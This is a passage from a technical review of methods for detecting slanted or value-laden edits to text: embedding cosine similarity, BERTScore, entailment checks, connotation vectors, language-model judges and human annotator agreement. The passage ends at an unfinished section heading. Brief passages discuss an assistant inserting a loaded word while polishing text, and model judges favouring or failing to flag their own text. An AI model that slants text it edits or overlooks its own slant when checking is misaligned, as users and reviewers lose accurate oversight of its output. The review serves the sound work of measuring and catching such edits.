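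BERTScore compares words instead of whole texts. It gives each word a vector that depends on its context, pairs the word with the most similar one in the other text, and averages the cosine similarities of the pairs. *BERTScore* (2019) reports that the measure handles synonyms and changes in word order well. It also reports a high score for a translation with "Tuesday" in place of "Monday".

The third check uses an entailment model, which takes two texts and estimates whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Running the model in both directions tests for added claims as well as dropped ones. *RewriteLM* (Shu, Luo and colleagues, 2023) used this check to train a rewriting model at Google. A rewrite earned no reward if its entailment score fell below 0.7 in either direction. The reward also depended on the amount of rewording and, for some tasks, on length,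 but not on tone. This kind of training therefore does not discourage a loaded word that passes the entailment check.

Some developers now score tone separately from meaning. In *Short-form Text Rewriting with Phi Silica* (2026), a language model gives each output of a rewriting tool one score for similarity of meaning and another for tone.

Developers sometimes want a measure that ignores tone. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer* (2025) reports that earlier research on removing insults from comments used the cosine similarity between the toxic and cleaned versions to measure how much content survived. A score that dropped whenever an insult was removed would have been useless for that purpose.

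### Why cosine similarity misses evaluation

Moghadasi (2026), in *Semantically Rich, Metrically Affect-Blind*, tested eleven encoders from 2021 to 2026 on sentences from film reviews with positive or negative labels. The vectors contained the sentiment. With the best encoder, Qwen3-Embedding-4B, a linear probe (a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the numbers in a vector) predicted the label correctly 91.3% of the time. But the cosine between vectors hardly depended on sentiment. The average cosine was only 0.003 to 0.064 higher for sentences with the same sentiment than for sentences with opposite sentiments, and newer or larger encoders did no better.

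Moghadasi attributes this to dilution. Cosine similarity combines every direction in which the vectors vary, and the direction separating positive from negative sentences accounts for little of that variation. Its share was 2.4% to 6.7% in the four encoders with published figures. If the two sentiments are equally common and every vector has length 1, the difference in average similarity can't exceed twice that share. A 4% share therefore limits the difference to 0.08, however accurate the probe is.

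The likely cause is that encoders are trained to give similar vectors to texts on the same topic, and "this film is superb" and "this film is dreadful" differ by only one word. *Sentiment-Aware Measure (SAM) for Evaluating Sentiment Transfer by Machine Translation Systems* (2021) makes a similar point about BERTScore, which depends on word vectors. Words with opposite meanings occur in similar contexts, so their vectors are alike.

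Moghadasi's study is a single-author preprint, and some of its numbers need careful interpretation. The same calculation for the topic of news articles gave differences of only 0.02 to 0.08, although encoders are good at matching topics. A small difference is therefore weak evidence that an encoder fails to detect a property, as Moghadasi acknowledges. In a more convincing test, Qwen3-Embedding-4B ranked sentences by their similarity to a given one. It scored 64.3 out of 100 for putting those with the same sentiment first, compared with about 50 for a random order.

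Film reviews also differ from planted edits in a way that matters here. Two reviews usually concern different films, whereas a text and its polished version share nearly everything. For two vectors of length 1,

cos(a, b) = 1 − (e² + r²) / 2

where e is how far the edit moved the vector in the direction of evaluation, and r is how far it moved in all other directions. Suppose a planted edit has e = 0.2 and r = 0.1, and a harmless polish has e = 0 and r = 0.3. These invented figures give cosines of 0.975 for the planted edit and 0.955 for the polish. Any cut-off that catches the planted edit will also flag the polish.

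The probe's score for the edited text minus its score for the original would isolate e, and the sign of the difference would show whether the judgement became kinder or harsher. A tester would still have to try this on real edits, because a probe trained on "superb" and "dreadful" may not work on "axe".

Small edits produce this confusion in practice. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives a long sentence about research grants in which "may be available" becomes "may very well be available". The cosine between the two versions is 0.96, and negating one of them raises it to 0.98, so the pair that disagrees looks more alike than the pair that differs only in confidence. This is a single illustration, but *Distance-to-Distance Ratio* (2026) compared many substitutions. When the encoder averaged its word vectors, replacing a word with a synonym moved a text about as far as replacing it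 with a random word (the two distances had a correlation of 0.94). A measure that barely separates synonyms from random words is unlikely to separate "stop" from "axe".

*Measuring content preservation in textual style transfer* (2022) found that averaged word vectors stayed the same across writing styles, while the outputs of more elaborate sentence encoders changed. But an encoder that reacts to style in general doesn't single out changes of judgement.

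In a test on 800 news texts, cosine similarity gave almost no indication of how much an edit had changed the tone. In *Multi-Agent Large Language Model Based Emotional Detoxification Through Personalized Intensity Control*, Inoshita (2026) had GPT-4.1-mini replace sensational words with calmer ones, then measured how far each text's score for anger, fear and surprise fell. The cosine between the two versions averaged 0.846, and its correlation with the fall in emotion was −0.039. Inoshita welcomes this near-zero correlation because it suggests that a tool can calm a text without losing its meaning. The emotion scores fell by only 13% on average, though, so cosine similarity might detect larger changes of tone better.

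Moghadasi also tried to repair the encoders by training a small network on 4,000 labelled sentences to convert each vector into one dominated by sentiment. This multiplied the difference in cosine by between 7 and 61, but made the encoders worse at measuring general similarity. On a standard test of three encoders, the correlation with human ratings of similarity fell from between 82 and 88 to between 42 and 47, on a scale of 100. Joining the old and new vectors reduced the loss to between 2 and 12 points. A detector could tolerate the full loss if another program checked the facts, but the repaired encoder is in effect a sentiment classifier and, like any classifier, depends on the examples used to train it.

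### Edits that reverse a law

Raw similarity scores are hard to interpret because each measure's scores fall in a different part of its scale. *Style-transfer and Paraphrase* (2020) found that BERTScore averaged 0.91 for paraphrases and 0.83 for random pairs of sentences, so a score of 0.85 sounds high but may be near the bottom of the range that BERTScore produces in practice.

Baral (2026), in *LEXFLIP*, avoids this problem by comparing each measure's reaction with its own working range. The test consists of 373 small edits to Quebec laws written in French, each of which changes the legal effect. Replacing *doit* ("must") with *peut* ("may"), for instance, turns a duty into a choice. If m is a measure, s the original sentence, s′ the edited one and u an unrelated one, then

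margin = (m(s, s) − m(s, s′)) / (m(s, s) − m(s, u))

A margin of 0 means the measure didn't react to the edit. A margin of 1 means it scored the edited sentence as low as an unrelated one.

| Measure | Margin |
|---|---|
| Entailment in both directions | 0.670 |
| Share of words in common | 0.079 |
| Four sentence encoders, by cosine | 0.024 to 0.039 |
| Three versions of BERTScore | 0.022 to 0.035 |

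The encoders and BERTScore were less sensitive to the edits than a simple count of shared words. They scored every edited sentence below an exact copy, but the drop was so small that a cut-off strict enough to catch it would flag nearly any rewording.

Entailment did far better, but the model gave a sentence paired with itself an average entailment of only 0.78, when the score should be close to 1. Baral also included no harmless paraphrases, so the result measures sensitivity to edits but not invariance to harmless rewording. Baral adds that entailment models train on many contrasts like "must" and "may" or "all" and "some", so the model may have recognised a familiar type of edit. All of these edits are factual, and a detector that catches a reversed law may still miss a change in connotation such as "axe".

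### Whether entailment catches a loaded word

An entailment model is likely to miss value-laden edits, because entailment concerns what must be true if a text is true, and these edits by definition leave the stated facts alone. Even a perfect entailment model would therefore fail to flag any properly planted edit. Testers can sensibly use an entailment model to screen planted edits for factual changes, but doing so discards every edit that the same model could detect.

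An imperfect entailment model might treat "a mere £40,000" as a new claim that the original doesn't support. It would then label the edited sentence as entailing the original, but not the reverse. The evidence on loaded wording is indirect, but most of it suggests that entailment models rarely label such wording as unsupported.

In Inoshita's experiment, the original text entailed the calmer version in 95.1% of cases. In a second set of rewrites, GPT-4.1-mini also added a sentence of background. Entailment then fell to 27.8%, while the average cosine similarity only fell from 0.846 to 0.827. The entailment test was therefore sensitive to added information but not to the change of tone. However, these rewrites removed loaded words, whereas a planted edit inserts them, so the entailment model may be more likely to flag it.

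*ICLEF* (Saakyan and Muresan, 2023) scored pairs of sentences on a scale where 100 means that each fully implies the other. Neutrality edits from Wikipedia, taken from the Wiki Neutrality Corpus, averaged 79.3, while pairs in which one sentence was a more formal version of the other averaged 83.1. Factual changes among the Wikipedia edits, such as "murdered" to "killed", could account for this small difference. GPT-4 then wrote neutral versions of the biased sentences. A bias classifier rated these as more neutral than the editors' versions, yet they scored higher for mutual implication, at 85.6. If the score reflected the change of judgement, more thorough neutralising should have lowered it.

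Language models used for similar checks behave much the same way. De Lima and colleagues used one to check restated claims, and it passed 94.4% of the emotional versions and 97.2% of those in an authoritative tone, but only 80.8% of those that appealed to consensus. Its instructions allowed extra information that supported the framing, which partly explains the high pass rates.

Entailment measures would also raise false alarms on ordinary polishing. In a human-annotated corpus from *Paraphrasing, textual entailment, and semantic similarity above word level* (2022), 64% of paraphrases were entailments in both directions, 28% in one direction and 8% in neither. A detector that required both directions would flag more than a third of these paraphrases, even if its judgements matched the annotators' exactly. Light polishing probably changes less than many of these paraphrases do, so the false-alarm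 rate for real edits may be lower.

Entailment models can also make the opposite error when two versions share most of their words, because they have tended to assume that heavily overlapping sentences follow from each other. *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases* (2020) reports that such models often did little better than chance on pairs like "cat caught a mouse" and "mouse caught a cat". Not every model has this tendency, since the one in Baral's test reacted to single words despite the overlap. Models that do have it will miss small slanted edits and flag large harmless ones.

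Better models wouldn't help detect changes of order. The two library paragraphs contain the same four sentences, so each entails the other, and a correct entailment model wouldn't flag the rearrangement.

### Separating denotation from connotation

An alternative is to split each vector into one part for denotation and another for connotation. A detector could then flag an edit that changes the connotation but not the denotation. Webson and colleagues split vectors this way for American political vocabulary.

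Two networks were trained on word vectors from political texts. One had to produce a vector from which a classifier could predict a word's denotation but could predict its connotation no better than chance, and the other had to do the reverse. The two new vectors together also had to be enough to reconstruct the original, which kept the networks from discarding everything except the label information. The connotation label was the party of the speaker or the political leaning of the publisher, and the denotation label was the bill or policy topic under debate. Two of the four models had no denotation labels and were trained to predict the surrounding words instead.

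The table gives the cosine between "undocumented workers" and "illegal aliens" in each model. A successful split should raise the cosine for denotation and lower it for connotation.

| Training text and denotation label | Original vectors | Denotation | Connotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress, bill | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Congress, policy topic | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.95 |
| Congress, no label | 0.95 | 0.98 | −0.33 |
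| Partisan news, no label | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.76 |

The two phrases are near-synonyms in the original vectors, so an ordinary cosine check would pass the substitution. The third model separates them sharply, and it moved all 13 of its test pairs apart in connotation. But the model that used policy topics moved this pair the wrong way on both measures, and in the news model most of the 11 test pairs moved apart by 0.06 or less. The third model was trained on about 5.7 million sentences, compared with 382,000 for each of the first two, so the amount of text may have mattered more than the labels.

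A detector of value-laden edits would need connotation labels other than party. Party labels work for "death tax" and "estate tax" because politicians chose those terms to take sides. Members of both parties might say "axe", so a vector trained on party labels would barely reflect the word's disapproval. Connotation lexicons and Wikipedia's neutrality edits are possible sources of better labels. Rashkin and colleagues had some success predicting the attitudes a verb conveys from its word vector, which suggests that ordinary vectors contain information about evaluation as well as party.

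The denotation vectors would also have to preserve more of the denotation. When Webson and colleagues used the news model's denotation vectors in a search engine, the results became more politically balanced, but the share of relevant documents in the top ten fell from 78% to 37%. They checked only ten queries by hand. Even so, a detector with vectors like these could easily flag a change of subject as a change of attitude, or miss a factual change.

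Webson and colleagues' method also can't capture how context changes a word's connotation, because it gives each word or fixed phrase a single vector. They chose single vectors partly because vectors that vary with context are harder to interpret. "Murder" would have the same connotation in a report of a conviction as in an attack on abortion. The method also represents a longer text by averaging its word vectors, so the two library paragraphs would again have the same vector.

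## Language models as judges of an edit

A tester can ask a language model whether the new wording makes the council look worse, whereas cosine similarity can't be directed to measure disapproval specifically. But the model's answer depends a good deal on how the tester asks, and published tests differ in how they ask as much as in which models they use.

### Ways of putting the question

With single-text input, the model receives only the edited sentence about the library, where "axe" has replaced "end", and judges whether it is neutral. With paired input, it receives both versions and judges which one makes the council look worse, if either does. A tester can also have the model grade each version in a separate request, then subtract one grade from the other. Both texts then affect the result, but the model never receives them together, so it can't detect that "axe" replaced "end".

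A model shown two texts together may choose one because of its position. Careful testers ask again with the order swapped and distrust the verdict if it changes.

A model asked for a yes-or-no answer has to choose its own cut-off, and models choose very different ones. Grades avoid this problem but can miss a small edit. A model grading from 1 to 5 might give both library sentences a 4, even if it would have ranked them correctly side by side.

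The prompt may also define neutrality. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) compares the two encyclopedias' political neutrality. It gives its model judges eight rules based on Wikipedia's neutrality policy and asks for a rating on a five-point scale. Rewording the prompt left 86.25% of the ratings unchanged, and 95.8% did not switch between positive and negative. That may be steady enough for comparing encyclopedias, but anyone who compares ratings before and after an edit has to use the same prompt for both, because rewording alone changed about one rating in seven.

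### Planted faults in chatbot answers

An early test of model judges shows how much the set-up matters. *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues, 2024) tested whether judges would mark down chatbot answers that contained planted faults. GPT-4-Turbo wrote the answers and then inserted 22 kinds of fault, such as wrong numbers, misspellings and steps in the wrong order. Students checked the altered answers. The final set, called FBI, contains 1,884 faulty answers and 516 with harmless changes, many of them paraphrases.

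The table shows how GPT-4-Turbo did as the judge on two of the four groups of faults. A rubric is a written guide to what each grade means.

| What the judge had to do | Writing faults caught | Factual errors caught | False alarms on harmless changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade one answer | 27% | 33% | 17% |
| Grade one answer and explain | 43% | 46% | 29% |
| Grade one answer by a rubric and explain | 15% | 27% | 4% |
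| Choose between two answers | 27% | 48% | 7% |
| Choose between two by detailed rules, on a named quality, and explain | 36% | 58% | 28% |
| Grade one answer against the correct one | 74% | 89% | 37% |

The last column suggests that rubrics work better than simple prompts for grading single answers, contrary to what Doddapaneni and colleagues conclude. The judge with the rubric changed its grades less often, but a larger share of the changes were deserved. For factual errors, its d-prime (the distance between the two bell curves) works out at about 1.14, compared with 0.45 for the judge that only had to explain its grade. When the judge chose between two answers, detailed rules raised the share of writing faults caught from 27% to 36%, but also quadrupled the false alarms.

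Showing the judge the correct answer helped most. The judge raised false alarms on 37% of the harmless changes, but its d-prime for factual errors was still about 1.56. The comparison is rough because a flag here means any score below full marks, whereas for single answers it means a changed grade. Still, the result supports giving an edit checker the original text.

Llama 3 70B shows why the false alarms matter. When it had the correct answer to compare with, it marked down nearly everything, including harmless changes. It marked down 95% to 99% of the faulty answers in every group, but gave full marks to only 13% of the harmless versions.

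Sometimes a judge described the fault in its explanation but did not change its grade. Counting those explanations as detections improved the results only slightly. Explanations are still worth collecting because they distinguish a model that missed "axe" from one that detected it but rated it unimportant.

FBI provides little evidence about tone. It groups lapses of tone with inconsistent terminology under "consistency", a category with 84 answers in total. A sudden change of tone within an answer is also easier to see than one hostile verb used consistently.

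### Neutrality edits, one sentence at a time

Ashkinaze and colleagues asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Mistral Medium, in the versions available in early 2024, to classify sentences from the Wiki Neutrality Corpus (WNC) as neutral or biased. They showed the models one sentence at a time, either from before or after an editor revised it for neutrality.

Some prompts gave no definition of neutrality, some quoted five rules from Wikipedia's policy, and some gave a version of the policy focused on biased wording. Each came with or without ten labelled examples from the same subject area. This made 18 combinations of model and prompt. In each one, the model judged the same 300 sentences, half of them biased, so guessing would score 50%. The first figure in each cell of the table is the accuracy without examples, and the second is the accuracy with them.

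| Model | No definition | Wikipedia's policy | Policy on wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 57%, 56% | 53%, 55% | 53%, 57% |
| Mistral Medium | 57%, 61% | 60%, 57% | 59%, 58% |
| GPT-4 | 59%, 61% | 63%, 59% | 61%, 60% |

The average was 58%. Each figure has a standard error of about three points, and the choice of prompt made no statistically significant difference for any of the models. More elaborate methods didn't help either. GPT-4 scored 61% with a prompt it had refined itself, and 60% when it had to name the kind of bias before deciding. The best result, 64%, came from giving it 20 examples with the reasoning written out. But this was measured on only 90 sentences, so its margin of error is about ten points, and it isn't distinguishable from the 63% in the table.

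Across all the conditions, the models recognised 63% of the biased sentences and 53% of the neutral ones, a d-prime of only about 0.4. The models also erred in different directions. GPT-3.5 called 83% of the sentences biased without examples and 59% with them. Mistral Medium more often mistook biased sentences for neutral ones, while GPT-4's errors were about evenly divided. Every prompt told the model to count even a slight breach of the policy as bias, which may have raised GPT-3.5's rate, but Mistral Medium had the same instruction. A yes-or-no verdict therefore depends on a model's threshold for calling a sentence biased as well as its ability to tell biased sentences from neutral ones.

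Most sentences were either easy for nearly every model and prompt or hard for nearly all of them. The easy biased sentences tended to contain a strongly subjective word, as in "a brilliant demonstration of this change". The hard ones included "the bill protects Americans against discrimination based on their genetic information", where no word stands out. The odds of a correct answer were 1.9 times as high when the editor had made a medium-sized change as when the change was small.

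Strong words also caused false alarms. GPT-4 flagged a neutral sentence reporting that an advertisement had called Obama a hypocrite for not supporting armed guards in schools. It explained that the edit presented an opinion as a fact, although the opinion was the advertisement's. GPT-3.5 objected to the phrase "Zionist paramilitary organization", which accurately described the group. Trained classifiers make much the same mistakes with words like "illegal". These models would probably have flagged an assistant's change from "decision" to "brilliant decision", but they might not have flagged "finally ended".

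Some of the sentences may have been impossible to classify alone. One labeled "biased" just describes how far people can see over Illinois and Lake Michigan in clear weather, and few people could say what was wrong with it without seeing what the editor changed. The models never saw the other version, so the test doesn't establish how well they would have judged an edit. It does suggest that in early 2024, a reader who pasted a finished article into a chatbot and asked whether it was slanted shouldn't have put much trust in the answer.

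Ashkinaze and colleagues tested whether mislabelled pairs explained the low scores. When they changed 5.6% of the "biased" labels to "neutral", matching the error rate Pryzant and colleagues had estimated, average accuracy barely changed. They also cite a similar result from Reddit moderation, where a language model left 92% of acceptable posts alone but caught only 43% of those that broke a rule.

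### Rewriting the biased sentences

The same study then told GPT-4 that each of 200 sentences was biased and asked it for a neutral version, using four prompts per sentence. Two of the prompts made the model criticise the sentence before rewriting it. One of these two, and one of the other two, also told it to change as little as possible.

GPT-4 removed 79% of the words that the Wikipedia editors had removed, but only 37% of its removals matched theirs. Not counting function words, it changed an average of 13.9 words per sentence, compared with the editors' 3.8, and it added more words than it removed. Telling it to make minimal changes, without the critique, raised the share of matching removals to 47%, but it then removed only 67% of the words the editors had removed.

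The 79% is not a detection rate, because GPT-4 had been told that every sentence was biased, and a rewrite that replaces half a sentence will often remove the loaded word by accident. A detector could have a model neutralise the polished text and flag each word it changes. Judging by these results, most of the flagged words would be ones that a Wikipedia editor had left unchanged.

The rewrites weren't always neutral. An editor had deleted "noted" from a caption that credited "the noted photographer Mathew Brady". One of GPT-4's versions also deleted the word but described Brady as "widely recognized for his contributions to photography". Two of the researchers checked 48 rewrites and found no invented facts. The most common unnecessary addition was a hedge or a mention of the other side.

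Crowd workers nevertheless preferred GPT-4's versions. When 147 Americans compared an editor's version with one of GPT-4's, without knowing which was which, they chose GPT-4's as more neutral in 70% of comparisons and more fluent in 61%. The preference remained in a follow-up that allowed ties, which made up 21% of answers. Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that better grammar influenced the judgements of neutrality. The participants were also ordinary readers who had done a short training exercise, not Wikipedia editors.

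This preference makes the detection scores harder to interpret. If readers often find GPT-4's version more neutral than the editor's, some sentences labeled "neutral" may still be slanted, and a model that called them biased wasn't necessarily wrong. Paired input avoids the problem because only the change needs a label.

### Small edits to scientific claims

Chen and colleagues used small planted edits, control edits and newer models, all of which the WNC test lacks. Seven models graded how well scientific claims fitted their evidence, before and after edits that three annotators had labelled. The cut-offs kept invariance at 0.90 or above. The d-prime values below follow from the two rates.

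| Judge | Sensitivity | Invariance | D-prime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.561 | 0.917 | 1.5 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 0.447 | 0.906 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.408 | 0.968 | 1.6 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.309 | 0.958 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.245 | 0.906 | 0.6 |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 0.168 | 0.979 | 1.1 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.093 | 0.979 | 0.7 |
| Average | 0.319 | 0.945 | |

On average, the judges left 94.5% of the harmless control edits unflagged, but they also missed about two-thirds of the edits that most annotators agreed made a claim go too far. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught the most. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite separated the planted edits from the controls about as well, but flagged fewer of both. There were only 96 controls, so the difference between the two models' false-alarm rates comes from about five edits.

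How often the judges reacted depended heavily on the kind of edit.

| Edit | Flagged |
|---|---|
| Strengthen a quantifier ("some" to "all") | 44.5% |
| Extend to another domain | 44.5% |
| Remove a condition | 37.9% |
| Turn one observation into a general rule | 35.8% |
| Widen the population | 29.9% |
| Add an intensifier | 23.5% |
| Remove a hedge | 21.0% |
| Control: reorder clauses | 8.4% |
| Control: make the register more formal | 5.3% |
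| Control: change the formatting | 2.9% |

Chen and colleagues distinguish edits that widen a claim's scope (the range of situations it covers) from edits that increase its strength (how firmly it is stated). They count removing a condition, adding an intensifier and removing a hedge as changes of strength. Average sensitivity was 0.383 for scope and 0.262 for strength, a gap of 0.121 (95% interval 0.052 to 0.189). All seven judges were more sensitive to scope, although Llama 4 Scout's gap was only 0.003. The gap was slightly larger among edits on which all three annotators had agreed, so unclear edits probably don't explain it.

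The two groups overlap, since the judges noticed missing conditions more often than some of the changes of scope. After seeing the results, the team tried grouping the edits by whether they altered an explicit statement of scope or a word of certainty or degree. This grouping explained 50% of the variation between kinds of edit, compared with 40% for the planned one. A grouping chosen afterwards nearly always fits better, but this one is consistent with the bottom of the table, where the judges noticed edits involving "may" and "substantially" least often.

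The judges missed more than three-quarters of the added intensifiers, even though these were visible in the text. Before running the judges, the team had predicted that deletions would be hard to catch because a missing hedge leaves nothing to notice, but that can't be the whole explanation for the missed edits.

While the test set was being built, another model in the study saw each original sentence next to its edited version and reported whether the second claimed more. It detected 24.1% of the scope edits and only 8.8% of the strength edits. This was only one model, and people hadn't yet confirmed that these edits changed anything. But in the set that people labelled, they confirmed about 85% of the planted edits, so faulty edits can account for only a small part of the misses. Evidently, a model can see both versions and still miss a change in strength if it regards dropping a "may"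 as tidying.

All seven judges are small or inexpensive models, and their makers' strongest models might do better. Chen and colleagues report results over four domains but don't name the domains, and their instructions for writing the edits refer only to scientific sentences. They hadn't yet tested two popular remedies, asking the same model several times and taking the majority answer, or having several models vote. Both should make verdicts steadier, but if every model misses "substantially" for the same reason, voting won't catch it.

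### How much of this applies to connotation

The difference between invariance and sensitivity also matters for connotation. A checker that rarely flags harmless polishing may be insensitive to small edits in general, so it may also miss a change from "end" to "axe".

The specific rates are harder to apply to value-laden edits, although some strength edits resemble them. Deleting a hedge, for example, makes a claim sound more believable, as does replacing "indicated" with "revealed". But Chen and colleagues asked their judges whether a claim fitted its evidence. A judge could detect the word "substantially", rate the evidence as strong enough to justify it, and leave its grade unchanged. The same judge might have flagged the edit if asked whether the sentence had become more favourable to the method.

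Strongly loaded words are probably easier to catch than "substantially". The WNC models did best on sentences with conspicuous words, and few adverbs in a scientific abstract are as conspicuous as "axe". An average sensitivity of 0.32 could therefore be too low an estimate for crude edits. It could equally be too high for "finally", or for a paragraph that mentions the homework club only at the end, where even a careful reader has no single strong word to object to.

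The false-alarm rate of 5.5% is likely to rise in a test of connotation, partly because a judge looking for changes of tone may flag a more formal register. Near-synonyms also differ a little in the attitude they convey, so a model asked whether "stop" is harsher than "end" will sometimes find a difference that readers don't.

### Newer models on bias and tone

A short search of preprints in October 2026 found no study that planted changes of connotation in a text, showed a current model both the original and the edited version, and included control edits. Liu's study using slanted news articles comes closest, but its models judged the articles without the originals beside them.

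Newer systems perform nearly as well as trained classifiers on single sentences. In *MABPD*, three agents built on language models analyse a text from different angles and then debate whether it is biased. An agent's claim of bias counts only if the agent supports it with evidence from the text. On BABE, the collection of news sentences labelled by trained annotators, the system had a macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for biased and neutral sentences) of 83.4% without training on labelled examples. The best trained system reached 84.1%. On whole articles, the system correctly classified 75.0% of 644 as extremely partisan or not, compared with 82.2% for the best trained system.

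These scores are far higher than those of the 2024 models on the WNC, but BABE is an easier test, as it was for the trained classifiers. The rule about evidence should help agents detect loaded words, since they can quote a word like "axe". It may make slanted order harder to detect, because each sentence an agent could quote from the reordered library paragraph is unobjectionable on its own.

A recent model has also done well at comparing tone in pairs of texts. For *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers changed the internal activity of a Llama model to make its writing more formal, casual, enthusiastic or restrained. Claude Sonnet 5 compared each altered text with another version, without knowing which was which, and judged the altered text the better match for the intended tone in 569 of 608 pairs (93.6%). The rate was lowest for shifts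 from restrained to enthusiastic writing, the direction most like adding praise, where it chose the altered text in 130 of 160 pairs (81.2%) and called the other 30 ties.

That test was meant to check whether the alterations worked, so a tie may mean that the tone hadn't changed. It also had no pairs with matching tones, so it can't measure how often the judge would see a difference where none existed. And a writer's enthusiasm needn't favour anybody. Still, the result suggests that a current model can rank two texts by a tone it has been told to look for. An edit checker has a harder task, since the change may be a single word and nobody has told it which attitude to expect.

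In practice, the assistant that polished a text is the one most likely to check it. There is little evidence on how well this works. In FBI, GPT-4-Turbo wrote the answers, planted the faults and acted as the main judge, but the study didn't compare its verdicts on its own writing with its verdicts on another model's. Doddapaneni and colleagues cite earlier research which found that model judges favour their own text. An assistant that chose "axe" as the natural word may well fail to flag it when checking the sentence. Using a different company's model removes the most obvious reason for the checker to miss the same changes, but models trained on similar text could still treat the same wording as neutral.

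A separate judge also has to score the right thing. In *Short-form Text Rewriting with Phi Silica*, GPT-5-Chat checks another model's rewrites for similarity of meaning, invented content, tone, variety and fluency. The tone score measures whether the rewrite has the tone the user requested, and a sentence can be as formal as requested but still unfair to the council. The developers calibrated the judge against people who generally accepted substituted words but objected to changes in implied intent. Replacing "end" with "axe" substitutes a word but also implies something new about the council, so a judge following those preferences could reasonably pass or fail it.

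## How well human readers notice and agree on slanted wording

People can act as detectors in a planted test, and their labels also decide which edits count as value-laden. Those labels affect the score of every other detector, because the score only measures how often the detector agrees with the labels. If a different group of people would have labelled the edits differently, even a perfect detector will appear to make mistakes.

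Suppose 60% of all readers would call a certain edit slanted, and a tester labels it with the majority answer of five randomly chosen readers. The label will be "slanted" only 68% of the time. A detector that perfectly predicted the majority view of all readers would flag every such edit, and so would disagree with about a third of the labels. For edits that 90% of readers find slanted, the label will be "slanted" 99% of the time. On a test set with equal numbers of both kinds, a detector's expected accuracy therefore can't exceed about 84%. Asking 25 readers instead of five would raise the 68% to about 85%, but few testers can afford that.

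A program can exceed this ceiling if the same five people label everything and it learns how they label. Its score then measures how well it predicts those five people's labels. Similarly, the neural tagger that outscored crowdworkers had learned to predict the decisions of Wikipedia's editors.

### Agreement among annotators

Studies of biased wording usually report agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which is read on the same scale as kappa. If about half of all labels are "biased", two people labelling at random will disagree on about half of the sentences. With that mix of labels, an alpha of 0.40 means that annotators disagree 60% as often as they would at random, or on about 30% of sentences, and agree on about 70%. An alpha of 0.21 means that they agree on about 60%.

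Those two values come from closely related datasets. The first is from *MBIC* (Spinde, Rudnitckaia and colleagues, 2021), for which American crowdworkers labeled 1,700 news sentences. The second is from *Neural Media Bias Detection Using Distant Supervision With BABE* (Spinde, Plank and colleagues, 2022), for which eight trained annotators labeled the same sentences. That paper then extended the collection to the 3,700 sentences used to test classifiers.

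| | Crowdworkers | Trained annotators |
|---|---|---|
| People per sentence | 10 | 8 |
| Alpha for "biased" or "not biased" | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| Sentences that a majority called biased | 60% | 44% |
| Sentences with no majority | 9% | 9% |
| Words marked as biased | 3,283 | 1,530 |

The trained annotators were master's students with at least six months' experience of research on media bias. They had to give reasons for their labels, and for the first three weeks they met weekly to discuss them. Training may have made them better at recognising slant, but it may also have taught them a shared convention, and alpha can't be used to separate the two effects. *An Interdisciplinary Approach for the Automated Detection and Visualization of Media Bias* (2021) attributes the crowd's low agreement to the difficulty of the concept, which crowdworkers struggled with even after detailed instructions.

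The payment scheme may also have affected how many words the crowd marked. For each word they marked, workers earned a small bonus if somebody else marked it too and paid a small penalty if nobody else did. This rewarded them for guessing what other people would mark, which isn't quite the same as reporting their own reading.

Both groups did better than some earlier ones. Spinde and colleagues' review of older datasets includes one with an alpha of −0.05 and another with average agreement of zero. More recent projects reported higher agreement. For *You Are What You Read* (2026), a collection of Hindi political news, three experts labelled each article for clickbait, selection, framing and omission, with a kappa of 0.65. In *Bridging Human and Model Perspectives* (2025), three researchers decided whether texts about the war in Gaza were biased and against whom, and reached 0.65 to 0.68.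 Both teams discussed unclear cases, the first in a meeting after a trial round and the second every week, and their questions covered much more than loaded words, so these figures don't show that agreement on connotation has improved.

*Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (Wessel, Spinde and colleagues, 2026) measured agreement on wording separately and found it was low. Its 354 American participants rated whole news articles for four kinds of bias on a six-point scale. Among people using the same definition, agreement (alpha) was 0.56 for political bias but 0.17 for linguistic bias (95% interval 0.06 to 0.27).

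Ratings also depended on how linguistic bias was defined. Three groups rated the same 300 articles, and the average rating was 3.77 when the definition concerned biased word choice, 3.40 when it concerned grammar that hides or highlights who acted, and 2.97 when it concerned demeaning labels. The gap between the highest and lowest averages was about 0.8 points for people and 1.1 to 1.5 points for four language models. A tester who plants both loaded words such as "axe" and agentless passives therefore has to tell annotators that both count. Otherwise, some annotators will accept the passives because they are looking for loaded words.

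Chen and colleagues required at least 75% raw agreement for their planted edits. The BABE collection as a whole would fall below that threshold, since its annotators agreed on about 70% of sentences. But BABE's annotators saw one text at a time, while Chen and colleagues' annotators compared two versions of a sentence and agreed much more often. Labels for planted edits may therefore be more reliable than labels for slanted news, provided that the annotators see both versions.

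### Readers' politics

Some of the disagreement follows party lines. In MBIC, annotators with similar politics, especially liberals, agreed with each other more than annotators in general did. *EVINCE* (2024) describes a 2016 study by Budak and colleagues in which Republican annotators often considered news about Republican scandals negatively biased, while Democrats considered it neutral.

Fan and colleagues saw the same problem while building BASIL. Annotators sometimes marked the mention of a policy they disliked as bias against the politician who supported it. A liberal, for instance, might mark the fact that someone backed an anti-abortion law as negative bias. The annotators could reconsider such cases in discussion, and comparing the three outlets' reports helped them decide whether a detail was relevant or slanted.

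Wessel and colleagues found that readers' political orientation changed their ratings by no more than 0.10 points in any category, far less than the choice of definition changed ratings of linguistic bias. Politics may still affect how readers rate individual articles. The articles came from left, centre and right outlets, and a reader who is harsh on the other side's articles and lenient on their own side's can have the same average as a moderate. An edit to a single text usually favours one side, so harshness and leniency would not balance out in this way.

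### An experiment with visual aids

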